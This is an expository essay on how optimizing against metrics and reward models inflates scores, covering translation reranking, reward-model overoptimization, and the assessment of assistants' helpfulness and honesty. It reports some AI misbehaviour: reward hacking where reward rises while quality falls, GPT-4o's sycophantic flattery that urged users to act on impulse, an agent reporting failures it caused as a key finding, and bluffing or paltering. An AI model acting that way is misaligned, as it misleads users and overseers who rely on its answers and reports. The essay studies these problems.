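Researchers usually test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings on outputs that were not selected for their scores. Developers then use the same metric to pick outputs or to train a system, as they do with reward models. The metric may agree less with human ratings in these uses, because outputs it overrates are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones.

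### Picking the best of many

Suppose a system writes five translations of a sentence and keeps the one with the highest metric score. In the table, each score is the translation's true quality plus the metric's error.

| Candidate | Quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | −3 | 77 |
| B | 78 | +1 | 79 |
| C | 74 | +9 | 83 |
| D | 70 | −2 | 68 |
| E | 66 | −5 | 61 |

The errors average zero, and the scores correlate with quality at 0.81, which would be excellent for a real metric. But the system keeps C, the third-best translation, whose score is 9 points too high.

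Over many sentences these errors don't cancel out, because the system keeps picking candidates whose error happens to be positive. If quality and error are independent, both follow a normal distribution and the errors average zero, then on average

winner's true gain = winner's apparent gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here Var is the variance, and a gain is the distance above the average candidate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this relationship for reward models. Suppose candidates average 70, and quality and error each have a standard deviation of 5. Then half of the apparent gain is real. The best of 8 candidates scores about 80, but its true quality is about 75. The best of 1,000 scores about 93, with a true quality of about 81.

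So choosing by score improves the translations, but using the same metric to compare this system with another can misrank them. A rival that translates each sentence only once, with a true quality of 77, would score about 77 and lose to this system, which scores 80 despite being worse.

### Choosing translations with a metric

In many translation systems now, a language model produces several translations of the same text, usually by choosing each word partly at random. A metric scores them, and the system outputs the one with the highest score. If the metric needs only the source and the translation, researchers call this reranking.

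Other metrics need a reference, which doesn't exist yet when a system is translating something new. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the other candidates instead. From a set C of N candidates, it picks the translation y with the highest value of

(1 / (N − 1)) × Σ M(x, y, y′), summed over every other candidate y′ in C

where x is the source and M is the metric. The method treats the candidates as a fair sample of what a correct translation might look like, and picks the one that agrees best with the rest.

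Suppose a model produces three translations of the German sentence about the cancelled concert. M is twice the number of words that two translations share, divided by the total number of words in both.

| Candidate | Average overlap with the others |
|---|---|
| "The concert tomorrow is cancelled" | 0.78 |
| "The concert is tomorrow" | 0.69 |
| "Tomorrow's concert is cancelled" | 0.58 |

A correct translation ranks first, but the wrong one ranks above the other correct one. A trained metric would probably do better on this example, but MBR would still select for that metric's mistakes.

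In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use "metric interference" to mean using the same metric, or related ones, both to build a system and to evaluate it. They had one translation model produce 20 candidates per text, then chose among them using MBR with different metrics. The table gives some of their English–Chinese results. The baseline is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word and uses no metric.

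| Method | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 |

The translations selected with each metric scored highest on that metric. COMET's gain of 1.16 points would normally mean a better than 90% chance that people prefer the new system, but chrF fell by more than 3 points. These figures alone don't show whether the translations improved. chrF could be scoring freer wording too low.

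The distortion was clearer when individual texts were compared, as COMET rose by almost 2 points on average where chrF hadn't changed. Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores. Picking translations with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less. Developers train these metrics on similar data, so the metrics probably share some mistakes.

Bias can also enter earlier, when a developer uses a metric to select training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 examples out of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three metrics. The metrics again tended to give higher scores to models trained on their own selections, but nearly all of them scored selected data above random data, so the bias mainly made it harder to tell which selection was best.

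The proposed remedy, MintAdjust, estimates the scores COMET would have given without the interference. A statistical model learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics' scores, using translations that no metric had picked. It then uses those other metrics to predict COMET scores for the affected system. The method was tested on a system from WMT's 2024 campaign that had picked its translations by MBR with COMET. That system had come first in every language pair according to automatic metrics, but not in every pair according to human evaluators.

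The gains were small. On comparisons between this system and all the others, soft pairwise accuracy was 0.828 with both COMET and MintAdjust. On comparisons with three strong rivals, MintAdjust raised it from 0.678 to 0.685. One version reached 0.866 on all the comparisons, but it was the best of 18 versions tried on the same data, so selection probably inflated that figure too. Switching from COMET to MetricX made the rankings slightly worse, which is more worrying for current practice.

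### The automatic favourite at WMT25

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) presented automatic rankings so that participants could write their papers, but warned that the rankings might favour systems that used reranking or MBR. WMT's organisers had combined three trained metrics with two model judges, partly because they hoped the judges would reduce this bias. However, some participants had used the judges' scoring method as a reward in training. The organisers therefore announced that the human ranking, which they considered more reliable, would replace the automatic one.

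Human evaluation changed the results a great deal. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, had ranked first in the automatic evaluation for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Among the 16 pairs that people rated, it had the highest human score of any machine only in English–Korean, and that lead wasn't statistically significant. The table shows human scores out of 100 for five of the pairs where it had ranked first automatically.

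| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best machine according to people |
|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English–Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the automatic ranking placed the system too high because its developers had trained it with a larger version of one of the ranking's trained metrics and with the same kind of model judge. This is the most likely explanation for the general pattern, but the Arabic result probably has another cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and metrics without information about the target language would tend to miss this error.

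Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good translator after being trained on metrics. Among systems limited to 20 billion parameters and public training data, it was the best in 10 language pairs. A developer who wanted a good small system could reasonably have trained it the same way, as long as someone else judged the result.

The human ranking couldn't remove all of the bias, because systems that ranked too low on automatic metrics to be rated by humans kept their automatic rank as their official result.

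### Choosing by vote in 2026

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam entry that selects translations using a model judge instead of a trained metric. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translated a text and then revised the translation seven times. Gemini compared every pair of versions from the same model twice, with the order swapped to reduce any bias towards the one shown first. A version gained a point for each win and lost one for each defeat. Gemini then compared each model's winner with the other model's versions, and the system chose the winner with the higher total.

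The team first tested the judge on WMT's human ratings from 2025, using eight translations of each text, drawn at random from different systems. Gemini picked the translation that people had rated highest for 20% of the English–Chinese texts and 36% of the English–Russian ones. Guessing would score 12.5%, and the trained metrics mostly scored between 11% and 18%.

The judge clearly beat the metrics, but the test was unusually hard for the metrics. WMT had used two of them to help choose which systems people would rate, and developers had tuned some of the systems on similar metrics. Most of the translations therefore already scored well, which made them hard for the metrics to rank. The judge may also do worse in the actual entry, since eight revisions by one model probably differ less than translations by eight systems.

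Gemini also helped write the candidates it was judging, and Pombal and colleagues cite studies in which language models favoured text from models in their own family. An evaluator who scored this entry with another Gemini model would risk the same interference that distorted the automatic ranking in 2025.

### When the reward keeps rising and quality falls

Reinforcement learning changes the assistant rather than only selecting among its answers, so the assistant can then produce answers unlike any the reward model learned from.

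Gao and colleagues would have needed an enormous number of human ratings to measure the effect, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimised assistants against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance, d, which is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised assistant and the original. KL divergence measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to answers. For picking the best of n answers, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. The true gain, R, followed these curves:

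best of n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from picking the best of n answers peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, the small reward model's score can keep rising while true quality falls. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

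Random error alone can't explain the fall, because under the formula for picking a winner, true quality rises more slowly than the score but never drops. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after the extra text has stopped helping.

Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had no more effect than stopping the training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, and correcting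 for answer length did not prevent the fall.

More recent work has asked how much additional preference data helps. In a simplified mathematical model, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit of roughly

largest true gain ≈ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(p × M)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the best of many normally distributed answers improves very slowly as their number grows. If a developer allows much more divergence than the data supports, the extra optimisation mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes.

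In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain for the smallest reward model, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. Under the square-root rule, going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a million would raise the largest possible gain by only about 41%.

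Aouad and colleagues also used a large reward model in place of people, so both sets of experiments treat the preference labels as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that labels can differ from what people want, for instance when a rater picks an answer that only appears to do what she intended.

### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it favoured pleasing users over being useful or truthful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

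OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

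Before release, the model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured it. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease and later called this the wrong decision.

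The company also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the measures in its trials with users. So the training and the test shared a signal, as they do when a translation team picks outputs with COMET and then reports COMET scores. The trial users were not the people whose ratings had gone into training, but that doesn't help if both groups like answers that agree with them.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, let some users try models early, and take hands-on testing more seriously. It said that behaviour problems could now block a release even when user trials looked good. Both accounts come from the company, and neither gives figures for how much each change to the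 model contributed to the sycophancy, so the thumbs ratings are a plausible but unproven cause.

### Publishing the best of many models

Even without training on human votes, developers can use them to choose among models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many unreleased models privately and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 private models in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

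Some of the advantage is luck. If 27 equally good models each received 3,000 votes that weren't ties, chance would put the highest-scoring one about 13 rating points above its true level. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. With the same number of votes per variant, luck would account for only about 10 of those points, so the simulated variants presumably differed in how much voters would like them.

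Picking among models that really differ can be reasonably defended, because users benefit if a developer builds ten versions and releases the one people like best. This defence fails if the public gets a different version, and Singh and colleagues report that nothing guaranteed that the model on the leaderboard matched the one available to customers. The defence is also weaker if the winner is good only at pleasing the site's voters.

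In the paper's experiment, raising the share of arena data in a model's training from nothing to 70% increased its win rate on a test built from arena prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is some evidence of how much a developer can gain by training for the arena, but it doesn't show whether the model improved elsewhere. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third.

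Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The company began asking questions when one of its models seemed to be getting too few votes. The researchers agree that private testing has legitimate uses, but they want the site to publish every score and limit how many private models each developer can test at a time, for example to three. The site's operators had already committed to a consistent sampling policy in December 2024, but Singh and colleagues report that large differences continued.

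### Which safeguards still work

Translation researchers often evaluate a system with a different metric from the one they trained it on. This helps only if the two metrics make different mistakes, and the results with COMET and BLEURT suggest that trained metrics have too many mistakes in common. Evaluating an assistant with a second reward model would have the same weakness if both models were trained on the same people's preferences.

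WMT also collects new texts every year, so that systems can't have memorised the translations. But a system that reranks makes a new selection for each text, so the metric's errors inflate the new scores too. Judging the selected output again is more useful. A second metric with unrelated errors would give candidate C a score of 74 on average, not 83. Similarly, new votes on the model a developer finally publishes would remove the 13 points of luck, though not any advantage from flattering the voters.

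At WMT25, human ratings could serve as an independent final check on Shy-hunyuan-MT because its developers had trained it on metrics. Developers routinely train assistants on people's ratings, so ratings from a new group of ordinary users can't provide the same independent check.

Collecting new human comparisons during training helps with part of the problem. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final quality by β × d × log k. They assume, without testing it, that the constants stay the same from round to round. The gain comes from training each new reward model on the kind of answers the assistant now writes. If the people comparing the answers prefer flattery, new comparisons won't correct that.

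A check on an assistant therefore needs information that the training ratings lacked, such as an expert's view of the advice or a record of how it worked out. Developers also have to avoid using the check too often. If a company revises a model twenty times and releases the version that scores best on its sycophancy test, that score will be too favourable for the same reason as candidate C's, even if nobody trained on the test. The company could keep a second set of prompts and expert raters to test only the chosen version, and replace both once it starts revising the model in response to the raters' judgements.

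## Assessing helpfulness

A record of how an assistant's advice worked out can reveal mistakes that raters miss, but only if someone has decided what the advice should achieve. An answer is helpful to the extent that it gets the user closer to her goal than she would have been without it.

Suppose two people ask an assistant how to reset a router, and it tells both, "Push a pin into the small hole at the back and hold it there for ten seconds." The first bought the router second-hand and wants to clear the previous owner's settings, so this answer is all he needs. The second has a connection that keeps dropping. She wrote "reset" but wants to restart the router, which she could do by unplugging it. If she uses the pin, she will erase the settings her provider gave her and may lose her internet connection completely.

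The answer is fluent in both cases and does what the request literally asks, which is all that instruction following requires. It may also satisfy the second user until she tries it. She will probably give it a thumbs-up if the site asks for a rating straight away. But she might be annoyed to read "Leave the router alone, there's an outage in your street", which doesn't answer her question but would save her an evening.

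A bilingual rater could judge the adequacy of a German translation of the router instructions without knowing who owns the router, because adequacy depends only on the two texts. Helpfulness also depends on the person and what she plans to do. Translation researchers still have to consider the reader, though. Someone who receives a letter in German may only want to know whether it is a bill or an advertisement, and a clumsy translation is enough for that. A law firm that has to file the same letter in court can't use that translation. Some researchers have therefore tested what people can do with a translation instead of asking them to rate it.

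### What readers can do with a translation

The classical test is a reading comprehension questionnaire. Suppose a notice in a German block of flats says *Am Dienstag wird das Wasser von acht bis zwölf Uhr abgestellt*, and a system translates it as "On Tuesday the water will be parked from eight to twelve." (*Abstellen* can mean "park" or "turn off".) A rater marking errors would call "parked" a major mistranslation. But if the question is "When should you not count on having water?", most readers will get it right. They would get it wrong if the translation had "turned on" instead of "parked", though it would read much better.

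Writing good questions for every text takes a lot of work. Gap-filling takes less. Researchers remove some words from a reference translation and ask readers to restore them, using the machine translation as a hint. Here the gapped sentence might be "On Tuesday the water will be turned ___ from eight until ___." A reader could guess "off" without help but needs the translation for the time, so researchers need a second group to fill the gaps without it. The difference between the groups' scores shows how much the translation helped. The method brings back some reference bias, because a reader who writes "twelve" may lose a point if the missing word was "noon".

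In *Exploring Gap Filling as a Cheaper Alternative to Reading Comprehension Questionnaires*, Forcada, Scarton and Specia (2018) were the first to compare gap-filling with comprehension questionnaires on the same foreign texts, each translated by several systems. They also varied how many words they removed, how they chose them and how much of the document readers could see. They concluded that the results support gap-filling as a cheaper substitute. They also remarked that tests of whether a translation is useful for getting the gist are "surprisingly uncommon", although this is one of the main uses of machine translation.

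When someone plans to publish a translation, a more natural test is how much work it takes to correct. Researchers can count the edits, but an editor may spend a minute deciding that a sentence needs none, so time is a better measure of effort. In *Perception vs Reality* (Gaspari, Toral and colleagues, 2014), twenty experienced media professionals corrected machine translations and also translated comparable texts from scratch, working between English and German and between English and Dutch, in both directions. In all four directions, they thought correcting was slower than translating from scratch. When timed, correcting was faster from Dutch into English and slightly faster from English into German. A company relying on its translators' impressions would have rejected a tool that saved time in two of the four directions.

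In a hospital, the main concern is what happens if a translation is wrong. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) examined 647 sentences from 100 sets of instructions. Google Translate correctly translated 92% of the sentences into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish translations and 8% of the Chinese ones had errors that could cause significant harm. The harm ratings were judgments about what might happen to a patient who followed the instructions. The study did not test how patients used the translations, and giving them the dangerous ones to find out would have been unethical.

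None of these tests replaced ratings, mostly for practical reasons. A rater can score ten translations of the water notice, but a reader who has learned from the first that the water will be off on Tuesday can't take the test again with the second. Researchers can rotate texts and systems among many readers, but then differences between the readers add noise. Sensible readers also guess the right meaning despite mistakes, as with "parked", so two systems of different quality may get the same comprehension score. Each result also applies to only one use, so a system that is good enough for reading notices may still be a poor choice for drafting contracts. Developers, however, want one ranking, and WMT's metric researchers want a score for every segment.

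### Grading the work an assistant hands in

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six AI models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against its standards for staff, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met those standards. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks.

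In an earlier round in October, for example, six models each tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt and no human help.

The score is the share of an employee's criteria that the output met. The top score in that round was 65%, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier criteria, and every output would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word allowance so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these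 failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who knew the subject would spot the mistake, but a reader in a hurry could take it for an interesting result.

The graders here know the work and need the output, so of these evaluations, this one comes closest to a user judging whether her aim was met. But with only 11 tasks, scoring 20% instead of 80% on one of them would lower a model's average by more than 5 points, so part of a 17-point gap could come from a few tasks. The grades also reflect one employer's standard, and a new employee could have asked a question halfway through.

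The percentage doesn't show how long an output takes to repair, either. Of two reports that meet 82% of the criteria, one may need ten minutes' work on its charts, while the other may have to be discarded because its central finding is wrong. Translation researchers would time how long an employee takes to bring each draft up to standard and compare that with the time needed to do the task from scratch. This would be a useful addition to Epoch's test.

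The Remote Labor Index is stricter and counts only finished jobs. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on a freelance project with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept the agent's version. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 16.1% of 240 projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index launched. However, the evaluators are only standing in for clients, and the index gives no credit for partial work, such as an almost finished building plan.

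### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Programmers have an established way of deciding whether work is usable. In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the code that everyone uses. Automatic tests show whether the program runs correctly, but maintainers also care whether they can still understand and extend the code next year.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests, all written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to criticism, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what they could do.

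Cognition, a company that sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision whether to accept a change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and their criteria, each spending over 40 hours per task. Automatic tests and a language model, rather than the developers, apply the criteria to each submission (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). The benchmark therefore measures whether a change meets a maintainer's written standards, which, like any rubric, can miss faults that nobody foresaw.

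Each developer tried to pass the tests with a deliberately wrong solution, to expose criteria that were too loose, and then wrote a correct but unusual solution to check whether the criteria were too strict. A language model can also adapt the tests when a submission merely uses different names, so the benchmark, unlike BLEU, doesn't lower scores for unfamiliar wording.

The criteria can catch flaws that don't show in a program's output. In one task, a model had to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text as with a correct solution. But if a maintainer later changed the function, say to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each would be saved. This broke a blocking criterion, meaning one that a maintainer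 would insist on, so the whole solution scored zero.

This scoring rule differs sharply from Epoch's. If a submission meets 19 of 20 equally weighted criteria but fails a blocking one, it scores 0 on FrontierCode, but would score 95% if the score were simply the share of criteria met. The score of 0 suits someone who wants to merge the change without reading it, while 95% suits someone who is happy to fix it.

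Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version of the test, with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more weight on what the user needs but hasn't said. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, a thorough agent fixes both. Meeting such unstated needs is much closer to helpfulness than following the instruction as written. The best model in October, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. Grok 4.7 fell much further, from 47.6% to 28.6%, so the gap between the two models grew from 7 points to 16.9.

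The standard may now be higher than real maintainers' own, so code that a maintainer once accepted might fail. Cognition's reference solution differs from the original project's change in 80% of the tasks, partly because its reviewers found flaws in the original changes, including a security hole. Outsiders can't easily check whether the criteria are reasonable because, according to Lu and colleagues, the company had no plans to publish the tasks. Epoch AI's benchmark catalogue entry, *FrontierCode 1.1*, labels the previous version "Not enough info".

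### When people feel helped and aren't

People who grade finished work still have to predict whether it would help somebody. Randomised experiments can measure help directly by giving some people an assistant and comparing their results with those of people who had none.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models help people with medical questions. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who could use any source they liked. Users often left out important details, and they didn't always pick up the right suggestion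 from the reply. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But rating the models' answers to the full descriptions could not have revealed the problem, because it arose in the conversations with users.

Other experiments recorded what users believed about the help they had received. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer.

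This was a small experiment with experts on familiar code, where an assistant has least to add, and the tools date from early 2025. In a 2026 follow-up with newer tools, the researchers saw signs of a real speedup, but many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which made the estimate unreliable. The slowdown has probably gone, but programmers may well still misjudge the effect of their tools, since better tools don't show them how long the same job would have taken without help. The translators of 2014 made the opposite mistake and thought a tool was slowing them down when it was often saving time. Because users can underrate a tool as well as overrate it, a developer can't correct their reports by subtracting a fixed amount.

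An assistant's help can also harm users after they have finished the task. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students mathematics exercises, followed by an exam without any aids. Students who had an ordinary GPT-4 chat scored 48% higher on the exercises than students who had only their books and notes, but 17% lower on the exam, and they didn't think they had learned less. A second version, which gave hints instead of solutions, improved exercise scores by 127% and didn't significantly lower exam scores. Students who used it thought they had done better on the exam, though they hadn't.

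A thumbs-up after the exercises would have been sincere in either group but uninformative about the exam, where only the ordinary chat did significant harm.

### Whether users' preferences should be the standard

Developers who optimise measured results should still consider what users like, because somebody has to choose which results to measure, and the user has the best claim to do so. She knows what she wants better than anyone else does, and she has to live with what she gets. Becker and colleagues measured time, but a programmer might gladly take longer if the work were less tiring. FrontierCode's criteria suit code that strangers will maintain for years, but someone who wants to rename 300 holiday photos once needs far less. An assistant built to an expert's idea of a good result could be worse for the user in every way she cares about.

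Even on this view, it matters how developers find out what users prefer. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared people's choices about when to use AI for writing with their explanations. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had almost no correlation with their choices, while the effort a piece of writing would take had a correlation of about 0.6. They hadn't dismissed effort, which had an average rank of 2.18 to urgency's 2.06. Still, a developer who built a tool around urgent messages because users asked for it would have been disappointed.

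People's reactions to actual answers seem to be a better guide to what they want than their general statements. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that people who said they cared about a quality did favour models that other people considered strong on it, but didn't favour answers that scored higher on measurable stand-ins for it. Their written feedback was more revealing. Length counted for less in the ratings of people who had requested brevity, even in a previous conversation, and for more in the ratings of those who had wanted longer answers. So an assistant would do better to remember that a user once complained about a long answer than to ask her to rank "conciseness" against "depth" on a settings page.

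However, users' authority over their own aims doesn't make them good judges of whether those aims were met. The programmers who believed they had saved time were mistaken about a fact. Users may also reward flattery because they mistake it for sound advice. If a user would stop preferring an answer once she learned the truth, her preference is poor evidence that the answer helps her.

Asking users later solves part of the problem. The woman with the router would change her rating as soon as she had tried the pin. But the programmers gave their estimates after finishing the work and were still wrong, and the owner of a program with badly routed warnings may never connect next year's missing log entries with the assistant. To find problems like these, someone has to compare people who use the assistant with people who don't, or have an expert inspect the work.

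The student is the hardest case because she has two aims. She wants to finish the exercises tonight, and she wants to pass the exam in June. If the assistant refuses to give her the solution, it puts the exam first without asking her. If it gives her the solution, she may think she understands the material when she has only copied it. It could instead tell her that copying solutions tends to lower exam marks, and then do as she asks. Some students would still take the solution, a few of them for good reasons, such as a deadline in another subject. The choices students make after this warning would be better evidence of what helps them than ratings from students who didn't know that copying could lower their marks.

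Measuring the outcome of every answer would be too expensive, but developers would need only a small sample to find out where they can trust ratings. The statistical method that corrects a translation metric with a small sample of human ratings would also work here, with users' ratings replacing the metric and measured outcomes, such as exam results or working times, replacing the human ratings. For café names, ratings and outcomes would hardly differ, since the name is mostly meant to please the owner. For mathematics homework, ratings may predict exam results so poorly that using them would hardly reduce the number of exams needed.

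## Assessing honesty

A reader who knows only English can tell when an English translation is clumsy, but not when it is wrong. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The mistranslation was fluent, so its wording gave nobody a reason to check it.

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, cite this case and test how such errors affect people's trust in a translation system. They showed American volunteers five news translations, supposedly all from one system. The first three and the last were good. The fourth was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent but misleading for a third. After rating each translation, the volunteers saw a human translation of the same passage and could revise their ratings.

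Among the 32 people who saw the clumsy translation, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31, then recovered with the next good translation. Among the 28 who saw the misleading one, it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw only good translations. Trust in the misleading translation itself rose slightly, from 3.00 to 3.11, after people read the correct version.

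Everyone counted in the third group had first picked the wrong meaning in a comprehension question, so the translation had misled them. But nobody checked whether they understood the human translation, and some may never have noticed the contradiction. The study was a small pilot with one example of each kind of error. With 28 people, the true drop could plausibly have been as large as 0.8, but probably not as large as the 1.19 in the other group.

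### Honesty, accuracy, calibration and faithfulness

An assistant's confident tone can hide errors much as fluency does in a translation. But a confident false answer isn't necessarily dishonest. An assistant is honest if it asserts what it believes, with as much confidence as it actually has. Three other properties are easy to confuse with this:

- Accuracy means that its claims are true.
- Calibration means that its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true.
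- Faithfulness means that its output says what a given text says, whether or not the text is true.

Suppose someone asks whether a castle is open on Mondays.

| Case | What the assistant has to go on | Its answer | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A guidebook that it has no reason to doubt, but which is out of date | "Yes, it's open on Mondays." | No | Yes |
| Lucky bluff | Nothing | "Yes, it's open on Mondays." (It is.) | Yes | No |
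| Misleading true statement | News that the castle is closed for repairs until May | "Its regular opening days include Monday." | Yes | Only in the narrowest sense |

The third answer meets the definition as worded, because the assistant believes every word of it. Most people would still call it dishonest, since it leaves the user with a belief that the assistant knows is false. The usual name for this is paltering. To rule it out, the definition has to add that an honest assistant doesn't try to create beliefs it thinks are false.

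Calibration doesn't guarantee honesty either. If half of a set of statements are true, an assistant that answers "50% likely" every time is perfectly calibrated, even if it knows which ones are true and is hiding it. Conversely, an assistant that sincerely overestimates its knowledge is honest but badly calibrated.

It is debatable whether language models believe anything in the human sense. As a working definition, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that the answer stays consistent across related questions.

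Some false answers don't reflect any belief in this sense. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The model had no stable belief to contradict, so it wasn't lying, but it claimed knowledge it didn't have. That is also a failure of honesty, because it violates the requirement of matching confidence.

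### What a rater can check

Translation evaluation is most useful for judging faithfulness, because a rater who has the source doesn't need to know what the translator was thinking. If a translator correctly guesses the meaning of an unfamiliar word, the translation is still correct and the reader loses nothing. The same is true of an assistant's answer about a contract the user supplied.

In the castle example, the first two answers are identical. A rater who looks up the opening hours learns which one is true, but can't tell from the words that one is a bluff. With more expertise, she can find more false claims, but she still can't tell what the assistant believed.

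The difference matters because the user will ask other questions. If the assistant bluffs about Mondays and is right, she has no reason to doubt it when it bluffs about a medicine in the same tone. To detect bluffing, researchers need evidence from outside the answer. They can ask the model the same question under other conditions, or collect many answers and compare its confidence with how often it is right.

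### Assertive answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well people's overall ratings reflect specific errors, and whether an answer's tone hides those errors. The results are for language models from 2023, which made more obvious mistakes than current ones.

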